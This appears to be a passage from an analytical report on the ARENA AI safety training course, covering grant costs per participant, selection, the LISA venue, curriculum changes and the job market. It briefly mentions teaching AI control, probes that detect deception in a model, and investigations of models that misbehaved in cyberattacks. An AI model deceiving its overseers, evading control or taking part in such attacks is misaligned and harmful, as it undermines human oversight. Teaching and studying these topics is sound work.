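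The second reader also pointed to a public grant from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a recommended grant of £245,895. If that paid only for ARENA 4.0, it comes to about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants.

The 2025 grant was larger. Open Philanthropy first listed it at £817,200, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists £845,790 after a May 2025 update. Neither entry lists the cohorts the grant covered. ARENA described 7.0 as part of its "2025 grant period", so a reasonable guess is that the grant paid for 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, which had a total of 84 participants. That is about £9,730 per participant on the original figure and £10,070 on the revised one. If the grant also covered 8.0, the revised figure falls to about £7,690 per participant.

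On the first assumption, the cost per person rose by about a third after 4.0. Better housing could explain some of that. Dividing the whole grant by the number of in-person participants overstates the cost of the course, because the grants support ARENA as a whole and its staff also maintain a free online curriculum. Some people get a lot from that curriculum without coming to London. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rated working through it alone at 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, though it could be isolating.

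Time saved is one way to judge whether £10,070 per participant is good value. If participants' self-study estimates are accurate, the course saved the 84 people five to seven weeks each, or about nine and a half years in total, at a cost of roughly £90,000 per year saved. A funder would probably want more than faster study for that price, so the case for the course depends largely on whether it leads people to enter the field or do better work in it.

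The cost of adding one person to the field is the cost per participant divided by the share of participants who wouldn't have entered it without the course. That comes to about £40,000 if the share is one in four, £100,000 if it is one in ten, and £200,000 if it is one in 20. The last-day reports can't show which share is closest to the truth. ARENA credited the course with at least four outcomes among these 84 people, or about one in 20, but three were unfinished hiring processes and the fourth was a part-time job. Comparing applicants near the admission line would give a better estimate. With the invented 19-point effect above, each additional person in the field would cost roughly £52,000.

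## What ARENA concludes about recruiting and training people for AI safety

ARENA's cost-effectiveness depends first on whom it admits. For all four cohorts, it mainly looked for applicants who were likely to work on AI safety rather than general AI development and who had the technical aptitude for safety research and engineering, especially in programming.

### Whom to train

ARENA advertises in a few narrow channels to reach people who already know something about AI safety. These include the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, AI safety Slack groups and ARENA's own mailing list. Applicants fill in a form, which ARENA expects to take no more than 90 minutes, then take a coding test and have an online interview. For ARENA 8.0, final decisions came seven weeks after applications opened.

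ARENA has compared the coding test to LeetCode, a site of short programming puzzles that companies often use in hiring. AI models can now solve these puzzles easily, and ARENA hasn't said in its reports whether applicants may use AI on the test. An interviewer could catch someone who doesn't understand the code they submitted, but ARENA describes the interview as a way to learn about an applicant's background and interests.

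| Cohort | Applications | Selected | Doctorate, held or in progress | Over a year as a software engineer | Current undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | about 350 | 33 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| 6.0 | about 280 | 31 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 7.0 | about 370 | 34 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 8.0 | 571 | 35 | 12 | 4 | 2 at most |

The last three columns count people who attended, and the 7.0 cohort also included four people whom ARENA had accepted from earlier rounds. Two of the figures are uncertain. In its report on 7.0, ARENA put applications for 5.0 at about 330. For 8.0, ARENA mentions both 30 offers and 35 people selected, but 35 is probably right, because eight of the people selected couldn't come and 27 started.

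ARENA selected about 9% of applicants for 5.0 and 7.0, 11% for 6.0 and 6% for 8.0. It called 8.0 its most competitive round, and 8.0 did have the lowest selection rate of the four. But more applications make a cohort stronger only if some of the extra applicants are better than the people ARENA would otherwise have selected.

ARENA doesn't seem to have planned the changes in who took part. It said that the larger number of doctoral researchers in 5.0 was not deliberate, and suggested that they did well because ARENA valued serious engagement with AI safety. In the next round, undergraduates performed unusually well. ARENA accepted four of them and felt that their progress justified the decision. Ages in that cohort ranged from 18 to 53. In 8.0, many participants were academics hoping to move into AI safety from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

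ARENA contrasted 8.0 with earlier cohorts that it described as weighted towards mid-career software engineers. The numbers don't really support this description: people with more than a year of software engineering never made up more than a quarter of a cohort, and in 5.0, people with or working towards doctorates outnumbered them two to one.

ARENA concludes that there is no single right background, although it stresses that the course isn't for complete beginners. Its evidence is mostly that people from different backgrounds enjoyed the course and felt they had met their goals. ARENA could also make at least a rough comparison of what each group learned and did next, since its four cohorts included 37 people with or working towards doctorates and 22 with more than a year of software engineering experience.

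ARENA also treats participants' starting self-ratings as a sign that its selection works, because the ratings show that participants have some foundations and plenty of room to improve. The average starting score for neural networks was 6.8 in ARENA 5.0 and 6.0, 6.2 in 7.0, and 5.7 in 8.0. ARENA judged the starting level suitable each time, so it is unclear what score it would have taken as evidence of poor selection.

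### Skills that AI companies also want

ARENA screens for motive because the course could backfire. Someone who can fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning can use that skill to make models safer or simply more capable. RLHF is both an alignment method and part of what made chatbots good products. In ARENA 8.0, the two guest speakers on reinforcement learning came from Google DeepMind and Meta, which both build advanced AI.

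There is a reasonable case that the harm is small. AI companies can hire from a very large pool of engineers, so one more makes little difference to them, whereas AI safety is a much smaller field. The argument is weaker for exceptional engineers, whom ARENA tries to select. It also assumes that most participants go into safety work. On the last day, nearly all of them planned to, but a well-paid offer from a product team could change that, and ARENA hasn't reported how many former participants now work on general AI development.

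Narrow advertising reduces this risk because people who read AI safety Slack channels are more likely to want safety careers, but they are also more likely to enter the field without ARENA. Someone who had never considered AI safety might change direction because of the course, or might take the free training and work on something else. ARENA has mostly chosen the lower-risk option of recruiting people already interested in safety. The doctoral researchers from other fields in 8.0 are a compromise, since they had shown enough interest to apply but hadn't yet committed their careers to AI safety.

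### Where to train

ARENA's case for LISA is that people learn about a field by spending time with people who work in it. Participants in 8.0 repeatedly told ARENA they had learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. One participant in 6.0, who had hoped to meet research collaborators, said that being there had "opened a door for me into the UK mech interp research community".

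When ARENA asked how valuable it was to be at LISA, the average rating out of 10 was 8.9 in ARENA 4.0, 9.6 in 5.0, 9.7 in 6.0, 9.9 in 7.0 and 9.4 in 8.0. The ratings in 7.0 were 26 tens and three nines.

The lower average in 8.0 came from only a few people. Of the 26 participants, 21 still gave a 10, so the other five averaged about 7. Four participants told ARENA that crowding had affected their concentration. They mentioned noise, talks next to the main work area and too little room to move between desks. Some also disliked the app-based entry system and a new turnstile. ARENA put the mixed reactions down partly to individual preference, but it also recognised that LISA had become much busier. The crowding could limit the programme if ARENA wants to teach more people there.

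The ratings don't measure how much LISA adds, because nobody in these cohorts took the course anywhere else. One version of the question is also about "being in-person at the LISA offices", which combines the benefit of meeting in person with the benefit of that particular building. A group in an ordinary office would have had the same classmates, teaching assistants and free meals, and might also have given that office a 9.

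ARENA could learn more by asking participants, six months after the course, whether they had worked with anyone they met from outside it or heard about a job from one of those people. If most had done neither, a cheaper and quieter office might do almost as well. ARENA could also compare its results with those of courses that teach its material in other cities, though their students and teachers would differ too.

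### What to teach

In all four reports, ARENA warns that techniques in AI safety "can become obsolete within a matter of months". It has therefore kept rewriting the course. For 6.0, ARENA rebuilt its exercises on agents around Inspect, which it had come to see as the industry standard for evaluations. After 7.0, it undertook what it called its biggest ever expansion.

ARENA added exercises on three methods to its interpretability week. A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of something, such as deception. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about that activity in ordinary language. An attribution graph shows how some of the model's internal features influence others and, eventually, its output.

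David Quarel wrote new material on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of from people's preferences. James Hindmarch added exercises on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to do harm. Participants in ARENA 8.0 liked the new material on control and alignment science.

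All this has to fit into the same five weeks. The alignment science chapter alone has five sets of exercises, each designed to take one or two days, so doing them all would fill five to ten of the 15 days in the three main taught weeks. In ARENA 8.0, some sets were too long to finish comfortably in a day.

Participants had already been asking for more time. In 5.0, only two of 28 thought the course was too short, and two thought it was too long. Eight of 27 thought it was too short in 6.0, five of 29 in 7.0, and six of 26 in 8.0. Some participants in 6.0 wanted two weeks of interpretability. In 8.0, ARENA found that people mainly wanted more time to absorb what they had learned, which is hard to provide while also adding topics. ARENA has been much more specific about what it is adding than about what it might cut.

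Cutting interpretability would be difficult because participants like it so much. ARENA asks everyone to name their favourite part of the course, and across the four cohorts 40 of 110 chose the week on transformers and interpretability, while only nine chose evaluations. But one participant in ARENA 8.0 asked whether the course should give interpretability less weight given the industry's changing priorities.

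Those priorities had been changing for some time. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards working directly on problems that matter for safety. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, was one of its eight authors. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

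Neither team was giving up on interpretability. Lindsey argued that safety work needs it more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, because people then learn less from reading their output. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

The participant's question is probably more about the balance within the week than about whether to teach it. The change is towards probes and activation oracles and away from finding circuits, and ARENA had added exercises on both probes and oracles before Anthropic published its update. ARENA's outline for ARENA 9.0 listed "pragmatic interpretability" alongside the older exercise on how a model chooses between two names. That exercise may still be a good way to learn how a transformer works, even if fewer researchers now work on finding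 circuits.

Agentic coding, in which a person directs AI agents that write and run the code, was among the topics participants in 8.0 most often asked ARENA to add. Much of the course consists of writing programs by hand, but an agent can produce a version of PPO quickly, so an employer has less reason to pay someone for being able to write it by hand.

Writing the code once may still be worthwhile. A reinforcement-learning program can run without an error message yet learn nothing or the wrong thing, and someone who has never built one will find this harder to notice. The same goes for an evaluation written by an agent, which may look convincing but not test what the researcher intended. But these are reasons to understand the code, and participants might gain that understanding from a few hours of writing followed by a few hours of checking an agent's work. ARENA could try both versions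 with different pairs and see which group finds more mistakes in an unfamiliar program.

This part of the course can go out of date quickly. ARENA's advertised outline for 9.0, which was due to start in October 2026, still included "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning", although GPT-4 was by then more than three years old.

### How to grow

After 5.0, ARENA concluded that it had fixed the main problems with the London course and that further improvements would be small. It planned to put more effort into helping people who used its material elsewhere, either alone or in outside courses it called "ARENA clones". Its plans included recorded lectures, walkthroughs of important exercises and guidebooks for other organisations' teaching assistants. ARENA repeated the argument after 6.0, now calling the outside courses "satellites", and proposed new content for a broader audience. Both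 times, it invited people to run a version of the course in the San Francisco Bay Area.

By early 2026, ARENA had moved its exercises from several pages to one online platform, and it planned to add user accounts and progress trackers. It also hoped to hire a full-time content developer that year, partly because demand for the material was growing.

After 8.0, ARENA's emphasis shifted to scaling up in the near future, largely because its in-person courses help people finish. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier plan, because if people mainly need someone to keep them going, better web pages will help fewer of them than another in-person course would.

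Outside courses could be a middle option, because a local group can also provide a timetable and a partner to work with. They can also reach people who can't spend five weeks in London. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for a full-time programme abroad. TARA considered its first cohort cost-effective and was looking for funding for another.

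Growing this way would give ARENA less control over who learns the skills. It can interview people for a place in London, but anyone can use the online exercises, including someone who wants a job making models more capable. The benefits are also hard to judge, because none of the four reports includes figures for how many people use or finish the exercises. An online course that 1,000 people start and 50 finish might still train more people than a London cohort, at a much lower cost per person.

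ARENA may be able to train more people in person without lowering its standards much. If it had selected 70 people for 8.0 instead of 35, it would have taken 12% of applicants. That is close to the 11% it took for 6.0, a cohort it was happy with. The comparison assumes the two applicant pools were about equally strong. ARENA would also need more teaching assistants, and either a second site or more cohorts each year, since LISA was already crowded.

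ARENA scheduled its next cohort, 9.0, at LISA from 5 October to 6 November 2026. The cohort was no larger, with about 30 places, and had broadly the same structure as 8.0. ARENA planned to include some alignment science in the interpretability week and to make AI control optional in the evaluations week. The reinforcement-learning topics included GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several answers to the same question against each other, but DQN wasn't listed. If ARENA has dropped DQN, it will also lose one of the few task questions it asked all four earlier cohorts.

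### Jobs, applicants and experience

During the careers part of the last week, ARENA held three talks in 5.0, four in 6.0 and two each in 7.0 and 8.0. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research spoke in all four programmes, and other speakers came from organisations including the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS. The speakers gave advice and answered questions about the job market. Since 5.0, ARENA has given graduates a certificate for their LinkedIn profiles.

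Participants liked the talks and the conversations with former participants, and several in 8.0 told ARENA that the evening talks were among the most useful parts of the course for understanding how organisations work and hire. But careers sessions share the week with capstone projects, and some participants in each of the last three cohorts wanted more time for their projects. The number who named the capstone as their favourite part fell from eight of 28 in 5.0 to three of 26 in 8.0. ARENA ran careers sessions throughout, so they don't obviously explain the fall. Still, a finished project might help someone get a job more than another talk would.

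ARENA warned after 7.0 that "the job market in technical AI safety remains highly competitive". Yet some employers say they can't find enough people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider that the main limit on its growth was talent, not money. METR had 35 staff, wanted to be many times larger and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview. MATS also says a shortage of talent limits work on reducing the risks from AI, and has moved to three fellowships a year to train more people.

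These accounts fit together if employers are short of experienced researchers while newcomers compete for a limited number of junior jobs. LASR Labs gives some support for this, reporting that hiring managers at AI safety organisations name research taste, roughly the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, as one of the most important skills they look for. People can learn to build an agent in a week, but they usually develop research taste over months or years of research.

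The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin. Barnes was speaking about one organisation, and a top salary of $503,000 doesn't show how hard it is to fill METR's junior posts. MATS and TARA both train people, so they benefit from the view that the field needs more training. As evidence against the explanation, Garg described in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term research jobs in AI safety, though this is one person's experience.

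ARENA's choice of applicants should depend on which account is right. If the field lacks experienced people, ARENA should favour applicants who already know how to do research or run large engineering projects and only need to learn machine learning. This was part of ARENA's reasoning for 5.0, when it chose more experienced participants because they could contribute sooner. Undergraduates would take longer to contribute and would need supervision from senior researchers, who are in short supply. More fellowship places would help undergraduates if MATS and similar programmes can find enough mentors.

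If there are simply too few jobs, training more people of any kind will mostly increase the competition for them, and funders might do more good by paying for new posts. Employers could help settle the question by publishing how many people apply for each kind of post, how many of those applicants they would gladly hire and how long the post stays open. A post that attracts 300 applicants and is still empty six months later suggests a shortage of skill or experience, while one with ten good finalists suggests a shortage of jobs.
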